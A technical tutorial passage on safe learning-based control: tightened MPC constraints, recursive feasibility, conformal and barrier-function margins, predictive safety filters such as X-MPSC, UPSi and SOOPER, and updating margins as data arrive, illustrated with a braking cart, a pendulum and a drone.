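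The drift example is an extreme case because its error is the same everywhere. With other unknown functions, the error may be positive in one region and negative in the next. A pendulum that swings through many regions then averages out some of the error, even if the function is fixed. Redrawing is therefore most dangerous when the error has the same sign along the whole plan, as with the cart's brakes. The experiment also limited the expected total cost of a run rather than the state at each step. Vignola and colleagues chose redrawing for their main experiments because it is fast and matches the earlier method they compared against.

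### The tightened planning problem

With a radius for every step, the engineer can write down what the planner has to solve. Let X be the allowed states, U the allowed actions, x the measured state, and B(r) a ball of radius r. KB(r) is the set of corrections Ke that the feedback rule may make for errors e in that ball. The planner chooses v₀, …, v_N₋₁ to minimise the predicted cost

ℓ(z₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(z_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V(z_N)

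subject to

- z₀ = x, uᵢ = Kzᵢ + vᵢ and zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, uᵢ)
- zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ B(rᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- uᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KB(rᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- z_N ∈ X_f ⊖ B(Lᴺ⁻¹ε).

Here f is the learned model, ℓ the cost of one step and V an estimate of the cost after the plan ends. The second and third lines are the tightened limits, which equal the real limits at i = 0, where the state is known, and become stricter at later steps. Suppose the one-step error is 0.05 and the state must stay between −2 and 2. Without feedback, at L = 1.1, the margin at step 20 is 2.9, so no allowed states remain. With feedback, at L = 0.9, the margin is 0.44 and the planner can use states from −1.56 to 1.56.

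The last line concerns the terminal set X_f. A plan covers only N steps, and a cart could satisfy every limit for N steps while heading for the wall too fast to stop. The plan must therefore end in a region where a known fallback input, κ(x), keeps the system safe from then on. For the proof that follows, three conditions must hold at every state x in X_f:

1. x is in X ⊖ B(r_N₋₁), so it is inside the tightened state limits.
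2. κ(x) is in U ⊖ KB(r_N₋₁), so the fallback input is inside the tightened action limits.
3. f(x, κ(x)) is in X_f ⊖ B(Lᴺ⁻¹ε), so the fallback leads back into the terminal set with some room to spare.

The cart's terminal set contains every combination of position and speed from which it could stop before the wall with b = 4. The fallback is full braking, which keeps the cart in this set if the brakes are at least that strong, because stronger brakes stop it farther from the wall.

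Koller and colleagues use the same idea with a simple backup controller and a safe region where it can keep a car stable, such as the centre of a motorway lane. Their extended paper relaxes the condition on this region, so the car may leave it temporarily under the backup controller as long as it never breaks the real limits.

### Why a safe plan leads to another

At the next step, the planner must solve the problem again from a state slightly different from the one it predicted. If it finds no solution, the guarantee from the first plan is of little use. Recursive feasibility means that if the problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. The proof shifts the old plan forward by one step to show that such a solution exists.

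Suppose the controller has a plan with predicted states z₀, …, z_N and applies the plan's first input. The real system moves to a state x⁺ at most ε from z₁. A candidate for the new plan is the old inputs v₁, …, v_N₋₁ followed by the fallback input. Let z′₀, …, z′_N be the states the model predicts for this candidate, starting from z′₀ = x⁺.

The new prediction stays close to the old one. The two start at most ε apart, and each step multiplies the distance by at most L, so

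‖z′ᵢ − zᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ Lⁱε.

The old plan kept zᵢ₊₁ at least rᵢ₊₁ inside the state limits, and the radius formula gives rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ + Lⁱε. The new state z′ᵢ differs from zᵢ₊₁ by at most Lⁱε, so it is at least rᵢ inside the limits, as the new plan requires at step i. The actions differ only by the correction K(z′ᵢ − zᵢ₊₁), and the old action margin was larger by just enough to cover it.

The last step is to check the end of the new plan. The old plan ended at least Lᴺ⁻¹ε inside X_f, and z′_N₋₁ is at most Lᴺ⁻¹ε from that endpoint, so z′_N₋₁ lies in X_f. This state and the fallback input then meet their tightened limits by the first two conditions on X_f. The final state z′_N meets the terminal constraint by the third.

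The candidate therefore satisfies every constraint. The planner will usually find a better plan, but this one is always available, and the same argument applies at every later step. Since r₀ = 0, the measured state and the applied action in each solution are also within the real limits. If a safe plan exists at the start and the one-step error never exceeds ε, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

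The proof needs an extra rule when the planner uses sampled models. The real state lands near the prediction of an accurate model but may land far from the prediction of a poor one. When the poor model is restarted from the measured state, it can predict that the shifted plan breaks a limit, and there may be no plan that is safe under all the samples.

Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding models that the measurements have contradicted. After each step, they use every model to predict the rest of the old plan again, starting from the new measurement. If a model's new prediction differs from its old one by more than a threshold, they remove it. For step i of the plan, the threshold is Lⁱε plus an allowance for the distance between the best sampled model and the truth. This allowance is zero at i = 0, but it accumulates along the plan and can become much larger than Lⁱε. Because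 of the allowance, the rule never removes a sampled model that is close enough to the truth. Such a model exists with probability at least 1 − δ, in which case the set never becomes empty.

For example, suppose a cart with b = 4.5 brakes from 10 m/s, and two of the sampled models have b = 4.4 and b = 5.7. After one step, the models predict speeds of 9.56 and 9.43 m/s, and the measured speed is 9.55 m/s. With a threshold of 0.02 m/s, the planner keeps the first model and drops the second. In the paper's basic version, the planning problem doesn't include feedback and all models share one list of actions, so only the state limits are tightened.

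They ran the complete controller on a simulated pendulum. They designed the terminal set around the upright position, using a linear controller that stabilised 100 sampled models there. The pendulum started tilted and already moving, and it reached the upright position without exceeding its limits on speed or action. This was a single demonstration, so the case for safety depends mostly on the proof.

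Prajapat and colleagues criticise the 2018 ellipsoidal method for lacking recursive feasibility. A controller without this property can still be safe if the tube around its last successful plan was correct, since that plan contains a route back to the safe region. When the solver finds no new plan, the controller can follow the rest of the old one and then switch to the backup controller. But it may have to abandon its task each time this happens, even though nothing has gone wrong.

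### Margins from recorded rollouts

A Lipschitz tube is often impractical for a large neural network because L is hard to calculate accurately. Some networks also predict from a history of measurements, so the state has to include that history, and each step copies most of it unchanged into the next state. Errors in the copied entries don't shrink, so L can't be less than 1 with ordinary distances, and the tube grows at least linearly. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* gives this as a reason to measure the errors at each horizon directly.

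The method applies split conformal calibration to whole multi-step predictions. For every held-out stretch of data, the engineer starts the model at the first measurement, lets it predict N steps from its own outputs, and records the distance between prediction and measurement at each step. The margin for step k is the conformal quantile of the errors recorded at that step. Errors that persist through the real data also persist through these rollouts, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether they are independent. An earlier conformal method used one width for the entire horizon, deliberately leaving out error growth to keep the planning problem feasible.

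A separate margin for each step guarantees coverage only at that step. To cover 20 steps together with 95% probability, the engineer could use the union bound and calibrate each step at 99.75%, which takes at least 399 held-out runs. Another method needs fewer runs. It divides each step's error by a typical error for that step and keeps only the largest ratio from each run. One quantile of these ratios covers all the steps together and needs only 19 runs, although with 19 the margin depends entirely on the worst run.

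The building study compared three controllers in a detailed simulation of a house, where heating and cooling had to respond to electricity prices while keeping the temperature within limits. One controller solved an MPC problem online at each step. The other two used a neural network trained in advance to choose actions. The network learned by adjusting its choices to reduce the costs and violations predicted by a dynamics model. In the conventional version, the researchers trained the dynamics model first and then left it unchanged, while in the new version they trained the model and the controller together.

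In a stress test, the tightened limits eliminated temperature violations for both neural controllers and reduced them by 99.4% for online MPC. Joint training also made the margin at the first step 31% smaller on average than in the conventional version. But the margins grew with the prediction horizon, so the tightened temperature range could become empty. Training the model to predict several steps ahead reduced this problem.

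The researchers added a separate check of the finished controller, since a controller trained with margins may visit temperatures that are rare in the calibration data. They counted how often the simulated house met its original limits and used Hoeffding's inequality to turn the count into a lower bound. If a share p̂ of n independent tests is safe, the true probability is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

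with confidence 1 − α. A perfect record in 100 tests certifies a probability of at least 87.8% at 95% confidence. In the building study, joint training raised the median certified bound from 0 to 0.814. This bound applies to the single step that the controller actually carries out, so it certifies much less than a day without violations. It may also be far below the true rate, as the example with 100 perfect tests shows.

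### Barrier constraints on ensemble predictions

Instead of calculating a radius for every future step, a planner can limit how quickly the system approaches danger. A barrier function h is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. A suitable choice for the cart is h = 10 − p − v²/8, where p is its position and v its speed. This is the distance that would remain between the cart and the wall if it braked fully from now on with b = 4. The planner then requires

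E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ κh(xₖ)

at each step, where κ is now a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.9 and h = 5 m, the expected value after the next step must be at least 4.5 m. The smaller h gets, the less the controller may use up in one step.

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) combines this condition with an ensemble in a method called PECTS. The controller begins without a model of the system or a map of the dangerous states. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns h from these labels while the ensemble learns the dynamics. The planner generates many action sequences, predicts their results with the ensemble, and discards trajectories that fail the barrier condition.

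PECTS picks a random member of the ensemble at each predicted step, so it understates errors that persist over the horizon. The barrier condition is less sensitive to these errors than a position limit, since it compares only neighbouring steps. But the planner still checks the condition at predicted states, which the real system may not reach.

The condition concerns an average, so it doesn't by itself say how likely the system is to leave the safe set. An earlier theorem answers this if h never falls more than D below its expected value in one step and its one-step standard deviation is at most σ. The probability of leaving within K steps is then at most

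T(κᴷh(x₀)/D, σ√K/D), where T(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ+ξ²) · e^λ.

The learned barrier only takes values between −1 and 1, so D = 2 is always valid but very conservative. Kaypak and colleagues prove a version that allows a smaller D and adds K times the probability of a fall larger than D. It also replaces √K with the square root of (1 − κ²ᴷ)/(1 − κ²), since early disturbances matter less when κ is below 1.

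With h(x₀) close to 1, κ = 0.99, σ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the earlier bound is 34%. If the disturbances are Gaussian and D is 0.22, the new bound is about 2%. But at κ = 0.9 the new bound rises to about 69%, because the condition would allow h to fall to 12% of its initial value over the 20 steps. A useful guarantee over a long run therefore requires κ close to 1, which makes the controller approach limits very slowly.

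Kaypak and colleagues report that PECTS outperformed the baseline methods in several simulation studies. The probability bounds require the real system to satisfy the barrier condition, but the planner enforces that condition using a learned model and a learned barrier, h. If the sensor has never labelled a patch of wet floor, h may be positive there when it should be negative, and the bound then does not cover the risk of driving onto it.

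## Safety filters and fallback controllers

The planner in the previous section chooses every action, so its cost function has to describe the task. A safety filter leaves the task to a learner, usually a reinforcement learning algorithm, and changes an action only when it cannot show that action to be safe. The engineer can then train any learner without building safety into it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, suggest that the same filter could even overrule a person learning to drive.

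### The nearest safe action

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter uses MPC with an unusual objective. Let x be the measured state and u_L the learner's proposed action. The filter searches for planned actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to

- z₀ = x and zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, uᵢ)
- zᵢ and uᵢ within the limits tightened for step i
- E(zᵢ, uᵢ) ⊆ Ēᵢ
- z_N in the tightened terminal set.

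E(z, u) is the set of errors the model may make at state z under action u, and Ēᵢ is the largest error set the filter accepts at step i. The third line therefore keeps the plan out of regions where the model is too uncertain. Only the first action appears in the objective. The others form a backup sequence, which shows that the system could still reach the terminal set after taking u₀. If the learner's action can start such a sequence, the distance is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

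Suppose the cart is rolling at 10 m/s and the learner proposes coasting for the next 0.1 seconds. The terminal set again contains every position and speed from which brakes with b = 4 can stop the cart before the wall. At 13.6 m from the wall, the cart may coast, since it will have 12.6 m left afterwards and needs 12.5 m to stop. At 13 m, coasting would leave only 12 m, so the safe action closest to coasting is to brake at about half strength, which leaves the cart just able to stop. At 12.5 m, only full braking is safe.

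The filter can fail to find a plan of length N even with a perfect model, because Wabersich and Zeilinger allow the system to leave the terminal set again, as long as a known controller keeps it within the real limits. The filter then solves the same problem with a horizon one step shorter. This problem has a solution because the rest of the last safe plan, corrected by feedback, still satisfies its constraints. If the full problem stays infeasible, the horizon shrinks at every step until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. At each of these steps, the filter still looks for the action nearest to the learner's, so it doesn't have to replay the old plan exactly.

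The safety theorem shows that, for any amount of tightening, the filter can handle model errors up to some size. If the first problem has a solution and the errors stay within that bound with the required probability, the whole run is safe with that probability. The theorem doesn't give a value for the bound, so Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding one by simulation. The engineer samples starting states and plausible models, runs the filter on them, and lowers the permitted error until every run meets the tightened limits. This is practical, but the stated probability then also depends on how many simulations the engineer ran and whether the sampled models resemble the real system.

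The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The model began with a little data from near the hanging position. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learner broke the limits without the filter. The experiment is a single demonstration on a system with two state variables and no random disturbance.

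### Allowing for unbounded noise

The probabilistic version by Wabersich and colleagues handles Gaussian noise. With such noise, an extreme gust could push the real system to a state from which no plan is safe. Their filter avoids this by starting each plan from a simulated state instead of the measured one. It solves

minimise ‖u_L − v₀ − K(x − z₀)‖

subject to

- zᵢ₊₁ = Azᵢ + Bvᵢ
- zᵢ ∈ X ⊖ R_x and vᵢ ∈ U ⊖ KR_u
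- z_N ∈ Z_f
- z₀ = the state that the previous plan predicted for this step.

A and B define a linear model. The filter applies v₀ + K(x − z₀) to the real system. At each step, R_x and R_u contain the deviation x − z with the probabilities required for the state and action limits. Noise does not affect the simulated state, so if the first problem has a solution, every later one does too, and the filter needs no separate procedure for infeasible steps.

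If the plan predicts that the cart is 5 m from the wall and a sensor measures 4.5 m, the constraints still start from 5 m. The measurement affects the action only through the feedback term K(x − z₀) and the objective. The guarantee is also weaker than in the 2018 paper, because it limits the probability of a violation at each step separately rather than over the whole run.

An engineer designs this filter in three steps.

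1. Fit the model and its error set. Bayesian regression gives a distribution over linear models, and its mean supplies A and B. The engineer takes a region of models with the required posterior probability and finds how far their predictions can differ from the mean model's, over a bounded range of states and actions. For Gaussian uncertainty the region is an ellipsoid. Wabersich and colleagues enclose it in a shape with flat sides, so that they only have to check the models at its corners.
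2. Build the tube. The engineer chooses a feedback rule K that makes deviations shrink over time, then computes R_x and R_u from the error set and the noise.
3. Find the terminal set Z_f. A small region around a stable resting state is enough to begin with.

The enclosure in the first step is conservative. Its corners are √(n² + nm) times as far from the centre as the ends of the ellipsoid's axes, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of actions. For the cart, with n = 2 and m = 1, the factor is 2.4. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 actions it is 13.9, so the error set may be far larger than the data justify.

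If either filter keeps replacing an action, the learner gets no direct signal that its proposal was unsafe. Wabersich and colleagues recommend penalizing the difference between the proposed and applied actions in the learner's objective. Their planning problem is convex, so the applied action changes continuously with the proposed one. Many learning algorithms need this continuity to improve a policy by small steps.

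### Five tubes or one: X-MPSC and UPSi

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single model with an ensemble of five neural networks. Its filter, X-MPSC, searches for one sequence of actions and predicts a separate ellipsoidal tube for each network. Every tube must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. Each tube's width comes from the noise variance that its network predicts.

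The argument for safety assumes that the real state always lies inside one of the tubes or between them. States between the tubes are safe because the limits are convex, which they were not in the earlier level-crossing example. In tests on a pendulum, a cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), a two-joint arm and a drone, X-MPSC had fewer violations than most of the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with, although one of them did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters wrong by 20%, reduced the violations by about another factor of ten, which suggests that inaccurate networks had caused many of them.

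Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that X-MPSC does too little to stop the planner from exploiting errors in the networks. Far from the data, a network's predicted noise is a poor guide to the error in its mean, so five narrow tubes may all look safe but be wrong. Their filter, UPSi, plans one tube around the ensemble's combined prediction. Only noise widens this tube, and the filter keeps the plan out of regions where the networks disagree too much.

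The test uses the ratio of noise variance to total variance introduced earlier. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement variance is 0.01, the ratio is 0.8. If the disagreement variance rises to 0.36, the ratio falls to 0.1. The required minimum was 0.7 for the cartpole and 0.9 for the pendulum and drone, so a ratio of 0.8 would pass only for the cartpole.

The ratio is easy to tune because it always lies between 0 and 1, but it measures disagreement relative to noise rather than to the safety margin. With a noise variance of 0.36, a disagreement variance of 0.04 gives 0.9 and passes. If the variable is a position in metres, the networks differ by a standard deviation of 20 cm. With a noise variance of 0.0001, a disagreement with a standard deviation of 1 cm gives 0.5 and fails. Averaging the ratio over the state variables can also hide a problem. If eleven of the drone's variables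 scored 1 and the twelfth scored 0, the average of 0.917 would still pass. An engineer who cares mostly about the roll angle should therefore check its ratio separately.

### What the UPSi benchmarks tested

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested their tube on the cartpole under favourable conditions. They supplied the constants the method needs and trained the networks on 30,000 rollouts. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets.

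The version of the filter used in the learning benchmarks drops several conditions of the proof. It ignores the errors from linearizing the dynamics, uses no feedback inside the tube, and applies the disagreement test only to the central trajectory. It also estimates the terminal set from earlier solutions and lets the solver violate the constraints at a high penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees, so the benchmark results describe the performance of a heuristic filter.

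They also chose the tube's size by the share of the predicted distribution it should contain: 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cartpole and 40% for the drone. The drone's margin is larger than 40% suggests, because an ellipsoid containing 40% of a normal distribution in 12 dimensions extends 3.2 standard deviations in every direction. A normally distributed error exceeds a single limit at that distance in only 0.07% of cases. The pendulum's ellipsoid extends 1.55 standard deviations, which an error exceeds in 6% of cases, so the pendulum has the thinnest margin of the three relative to its predicted noise.

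All three systems were simulated, with eight random seeds for each method. UPSi had fewer violations than X-MPSC on every system, especially on the cartpole and drone, and its returns were comparable to those of X-MPSC and of two learners without a filter. The paper plots violations and returns as curves and gives no totals for either. It does give figures for how often the filters failed to find a plan, how often they changed an action, and how long they took:

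| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Training steps with no safe plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps with no safe plan, X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Seconds per plan, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.7 | 10–26 |

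UPSi intervened more often but also found a plan more often. It changed at least 80% of the drone's actions, though many of the changes may have been small. Each drone plan took at least ten seconds to compute, which is far too long for a real flight. The pendulum version could run at up to 25 actions per second.

The comparison used X-MPSC's published settings and chose UPSi's by grid search. Such a search is harmless in simulation, but testing unsuitable thresholds on a real drone could crash it, so the engineer would have to choose them in a simulator and hope that they also work on the drone.

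### Handing control to a prior policy

SOOPER, a reinforcement learning method from 2026, applies a similar idea to a cost budget. It needs a prior policy, a cautious controller that stays within the budget but may do the task poorly. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. If the total exceeds the budget, the prior policy takes control.

Suppose the cost budget is 10 and the run has already accumulated a cost of 6. Five networks predict the additional cost of taking the learner's next action and then following the prior policy, and their predictions are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The average, 2.6, gives a total of 8.6, which is within the budget, so the action would be allowed. A pessimistic estimate based on the highest prediction gives a total of 11, so the prior policy acts instead.

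The filter must check each action before the system takes it, because even the best fallback can't undo a cost already incurred. If the estimated cost is at least as high as the true expected cost, every action that passes the check leaves enough budget to follow the prior policy afterwards. The prior policy must also meet the budget from the starting state; otherwise it is not a safe fallback.

This rule needs only an estimate of future cost, whereas a predictive filter needs a new plan at every step. That makes the rule attractive for systems like the drone, where planning is slow. But an estimate for the whole remaining run may be badly wrong in states the learner has never visited. For a cart that must never hit the wall, a predictive filter also enforces that requirement more directly than a cost budget does.

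### Computing a safe set from disagreement

A filter can also use a set of safe states computed in advance. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace this design to a 2011 paper by Gillula and Tomlin, in which the learner acts freely inside the safe set and a safe controller overrides any action that would take the system out of it. Reachability analysis computes the set by treating control as a game between the controller, which takes the best action at every moment, and a disturbance, which introduces the worst error within some bound. A state is safe if the controller can still avoid constraint violations forever.

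With an ensemble, the engineer can set the bound at each state to a multiple of the networks' disagreement there. For the cart, let the mean prediction be b = 5 and the bound be two standard deviations of the networks' predictions. The highest safe speed at 10 m from the wall then falls as disagreement grows:

| Standard deviation of b (m/s²) | Weakest brakes considered (m/s²) | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
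|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 9.49 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.94 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.75 |
| 2.5 | 0 | none |

If the networks disagree only at high speeds, the loss is smaller. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.0 above 8 m/s and 0.25 below. A cart at 10 m/s must allow 6 m to slow to 8 m/s and another 7.1 m to stop, for a total of 13.1 m. It would need 11.1 m if the standard deviation were 0.25 throughout. A cart that never exceeds 8 m/s needs no extra distance.

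Checking an action against the safe set is fast, but computing the set is difficult. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for the cart and 10²⁴ for the drone, and the engineer has to repeat the calculation whenever the ensemble changes enough to matter. Frauenknecht and colleagues cite poor scaling with dimension as one reason to prefer predictive filters. The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction, which is harder to notice. The disturbance bound then shrinks and the safe set grows, just when the cart needs a larger safety margin. Calibrating the multiplier on held-out errors helps only in conditions that those data represent.

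### What to do when no plan is safe

The optimization can fail while the system is still safe. The solver may run out of time, or the new plan may fail to reach the terminal set within N steps while the old one still does. In both cases the old plan remains valid if its error bounds hold. But if the brakes are weaker than the assumed minimum, the measured state may lie outside the old plan's tube, and the plan's guarantee no longer applies. The controller should therefore check that the measured state is inside that tube before relying on the plan.

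When the state is still inside the tube, a backup plan is the best first choice because it is the only option that keeps the original guarantee. But the plan runs out after a few steps, and infeasible steps often come in groups. Gronauer and colleagues found that one failure could set off a series of them. In most of their experiments, X-MPSC found no plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the two-joint arm it found none in about 39%. A controller therefore needs a rule for what to do when the backup plan ends.

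The published filters use different fallback rules. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter switches to the known controller in the terminal set. X-MPSC softens the constraints after N consecutive failures. The benchmarked version of UPSi applies the learner's action unchanged, because its terminal set has grown beyond the region where the original controller is known to work. UPSi's rule may be tolerable in a simulator, but on a physical machine it removes the filter when protection is most necessary.

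Softening a constraint means letting the plan exceed it by a slack s ≥ 0 and adding a large penalty for s to the objective. A solution then nearly always exists, and a large enough penalty makes keeping the violation small take priority over following the learner's proposed action. The slack also shows how much safety margin remains. Suppose the cart's model has b = 5 and the tightened limit is 8 m. With a slack of 0.5 m, the model predicts a stop at 8.5 m, and the real cart avoids the wall if its b is at least 4.25. It has lost part of its margin but won't necessarily crash. With a slack of 2 m, it is safe only if its b is at least 5.

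Stopping is simpler than replanning and works even if the planning software has crashed. It suits the cart, because full braking gives the best chance of avoiding the wall whatever the value of b, and a stationary cart stays safe. But stopping is a valid fallback only if the stopped state is safe and the system can reach it without breaking a limit. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind.

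An engineer can combine these options. The controller follows the backup plan while the state is inside its tube, then uses the terminal controller if the system has reached the region where that controller works. If the state leaves the tube, the controller brings the system to rest if stopping is safe, and otherwise solves the softened problem. It should also record the event, since leaving the tube means the error was larger than the design allowed.

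### Where does the first safe controller come from?

All these methods assume that a safe controller is available at the start. Wabersich and Zeilinger's method needs one for the terminal set, SOOPER needs one as its prior policy, and X-MPSC and UPSi need one to collect their first data. This arguably assumes away the hardest part of the problem, because the filter can't start without a safe controller, and an engineer who has one can already control the system without the learner.

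The first controller can be very bad at the task as long as it is safe. For example, a controller that keeps a cart still, far from the wall, is safe even though the cart can't deliver anything. Gronauer and colleagues used simple stabilising controllers that kept each system near its starting state. They collected 8,000 samples with these controllers, which is less than three minutes of experience at 50 samples per second. Some of the methods they compared against needed constraint violations during initial training, which is a more demanding requirement for a real robot.

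This reply is convincing for systems with a safe resting state, but less so for an unstable system such as a drone. Gronauer and colleagues say that a few attempts are enough to design a starting controller by trial and error, but a failed attempt in the air means a crash unless the engineers use a simulator, a tether or a net. The controller must also remain safe under every disturbance within the assumed bound, and a few minutes of hovering in calm conditions don't show that it will.

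A cautious starting controller also produces data from a narrow range of conditions. If the cart has only braked from 2 m/s, its data gives little basis for predicting a stop from 10 m/s, and a sound filter should block speeds that high. How quickly the cart can move beyond 2 m/s then depends on how well its networks can predict slightly faster stops from the first slow ones.

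## Relaxing the margins as data arrive

A controller may reduce its safety margin when new data rule out some of the dangerous possibilities that the margin covers. Suppose test stops leave the estimate of b at 5 m/s² and reduce its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1. A planner that allows for two standard deviations can now assume b = 4.8 instead of 4, and the speed cap at 10 m from the wall rises from 8.94 to 9.80 m/s. Set membership can give the same lower bound. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, measurements of 5.1 and 4.9 leave b in [4.8, 5.2].

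The smaller margin is safe only if the new range still contains the true b, and a record without collisions doesn't show that it does. A cart that always brakes from 5 m/s starting 10 m from the wall would stop in time even if b were 1.25, so a year of such runs gives no reason to let it go faster.

### Intersecting successive sets

Robust adaptive MPC applies the set-membership principle while the controller runs. Let Θₖ be the set of parameter values still possible at step k, and Δₖ₊₁ the set of values that could have produced the newest measurement. The controller keeps the overlap,

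Θₖ₊₁ = Θₖ ∩ Δₖ₊₁,

and tightens its constraints for every value in it. A plan that is safe for every value in Θₖ is also safe for every value in a smaller set, so an update can never invalidate an existing plan.

For a single constant such as b, the width of the remaining range is 0.6 minus the gap between the highest and lowest measurements. If the noise is uniform between −0.3 and 0.3, the average width after n measurements is 1.2/(n + 1), which is 0.4 after two measurements and 0.06 after 19. If the noise rarely comes close to either limit, the range shrinks much more slowly.

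With several unknown parameters, each measurement can add flat faces to the set, and its description soon becomes too long for a fast planner. Engineers often replace the set with a slightly larger one of a simple shape, such as a box. Each new box must stay inside the previous one, or the argument about existing plans no longer holds.

### Why a confidence band can widen

The bound βσ(z) of a Gaussian process can grow after an update. More data never increase σ if the kernel and noise level stay fixed, but the theoretical β depends on the maximum information gain γ, which increases with the number of measurements. At speeds where the new tests add no information, σ stays the same while β increases, so the bound grows.

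Suppose the engineer runs more tests at 10 m/s, and γ rises from 20 to 30. With B = 1 and δ = 5%, β rises from 7.9 to 9.2. At 2 m/s, where σ is still 0.5, the bound grows from 4.0 to 4.6 m/s², even though the engineer knows no less than before about braking from 2 m/s.

The remedy is to keep the overlap of all the bands so far. This doesn't reduce the stated probability, because the theorem covers all updates at once. With probability 1 − δ, the true function lies in every band and therefore in their overlap. With ten separate 95% sets, the probability that all of them contain b could be as low as 50%.

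Vignola and colleagues use the overlap to show that their learner always has a safe policy available. They assume that some policy is safe under every model in the initial set. Later sets lie inside that set, so this policy stays allowed in every episode.

The disadvantage is that a wrong exclusion is permanent. Suppose b is really 4.9, the current range is [4.8, 5.2], and a faulty sensor reads 5.4. That reading is consistent with values from 5.1 to 5.7, so the range shrinks to [5.1, 5.2]. The speed cap rises to 10.10 m/s, but the cart can stop in time only from 9.90 m/s or less. Correct readings lie between 4.6 and 5.2, and only those below 4.8 would reveal the mistake by producing an empty set. Averaging all the measurements would gradually reduce the effect of the faulty reading, but intersecting the ranges can't restore the values it excluded.

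### Clipping and discarding sampled models

A planner with a finite set of sampled models can apply the new information to each model separately. Vignola and colleagues clip every sample to the newest confidence band:

fₙᵐ(z) = clip(fₙ₋₁ᵐ(z), μₙ(z) − βₙσₙ(z), μₙ(z) + βₙσₙ(z)).

A value inside the band stays as it is, and a value outside moves to the nearest edge. If the new band for b is [4.6, 5.4], the five models 4.4, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.7 become 4.6, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4. The speed cap rises from 9.38 to 9.59 m/s. Each update starts from the previously clipped values, so the samples stay inside the overlap of all the bands.

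Clipping never moves a sample away from the truth if the truth is inside the band. The safety proof relies on one sample being close to the true function, and clipping keeps that sample close. When b is a function of speed, clipping can also correct a sample at one speed without changing it at others.

Discarding samples takes more care. If b is 4.6, a sample with 4.55 is only 0.05 from the truth but lies outside the band. Clipping moves it to 4.6, while a strict rule would discard it even though it is the best model in the set. The removal rule of Prajapat and colleagues, described in the section on prediction, therefore has a tolerance. At the first predicted step, this tolerance is the largest possible effect of the noise plus the permitted distance ε between the best sample and the truth. The rule removes a sample that is wrong by more than ε only if the error occurs at a state the system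 visits, and only once the noise comes near its limit in the direction that exposes the error.

The learner can instead draw new samples from the updated posterior before each episode. Fresh draws lie closer to the truth on average, but each new set could fail to include a close sample. Vignola and colleagues divide the total failure probability δ among the episodes, giving episode n a share of 6δ/(π²(n + 1)²), counting from n = 0. The shares never total more than δ, however long the learning continues. At δ = 5%, the first set may fail with probability 3% and the tenth with 0.03%. The required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of one over the share, so the smaller shares need not make later sets much larger.

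### Where the data come from

None of these rules reduces the margin much in conditions that the data don't cover. For example, the Gaussian process from the section on estimating model error has a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for the deceleration at every speed. Even if repeated tests at 2 m/s remove all uncertainty at that speed, the standard deviation is still 0.27 at 3 m/s, 0.43 at 4 m/s and almost exactly 0.5 at 6 m/s.

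The cart therefore has to increase its speed in steps. Tests at 2 m/s may justify a stop from 3 m/s, which provides data for a stop from 4 m/s. Safe exploration means choosing informative tests that keep the system within its limits. A learner that only maximises reward may never run such tests. If slow laps already earn a high reward and the model predicts no benefit from going a little faster, the cart keeps repeating them, and its margins at higher speeds never shrink.

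Uncertainty can guide the choice of tests. Let sₙ(z) be the length of the vector of standard deviations at state and action z, and let Jₛ(π) be the expected sum of sₙ over a run with policy π, as predicted by the mean model. A policy with a large Jₛ visits places where the model is uncertain. Let Jᵣ(π) be its expected reward under the same model. Three policies for the cart might look like this, all of them already certified as safe:

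| Policy | Predicted reward Jᵣ | Uncertainty visited Jₛ |
|---|---|---|
| Slow laps | 10 | 0.5 |
| Slightly faster laps | 9 | 2 |
| Test stops from many speeds | 3 | 5 |

ActSafe, a method that Vignola and colleagues use for comparison, ignores reward for a fixed number of episodes and explores only to gather information, while staying within the safety constraint. In the cart example, it would choose the test stops during this phase. It then switches to maximising reward. The engineer has to choose the length of the exploration phase, and the cart does little useful work until that phase ends.

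Other methods, including SOOPER, add a bonus for uncertainty and maximise Jᵣ + λJₛ. The cart continues its slow laps with λ = 0.5, goes slightly faster with λ = 1, and makes only test stops with λ = 3. Because λ converts units of uncertainty into units of reward, a good value for one task may be useless for another.

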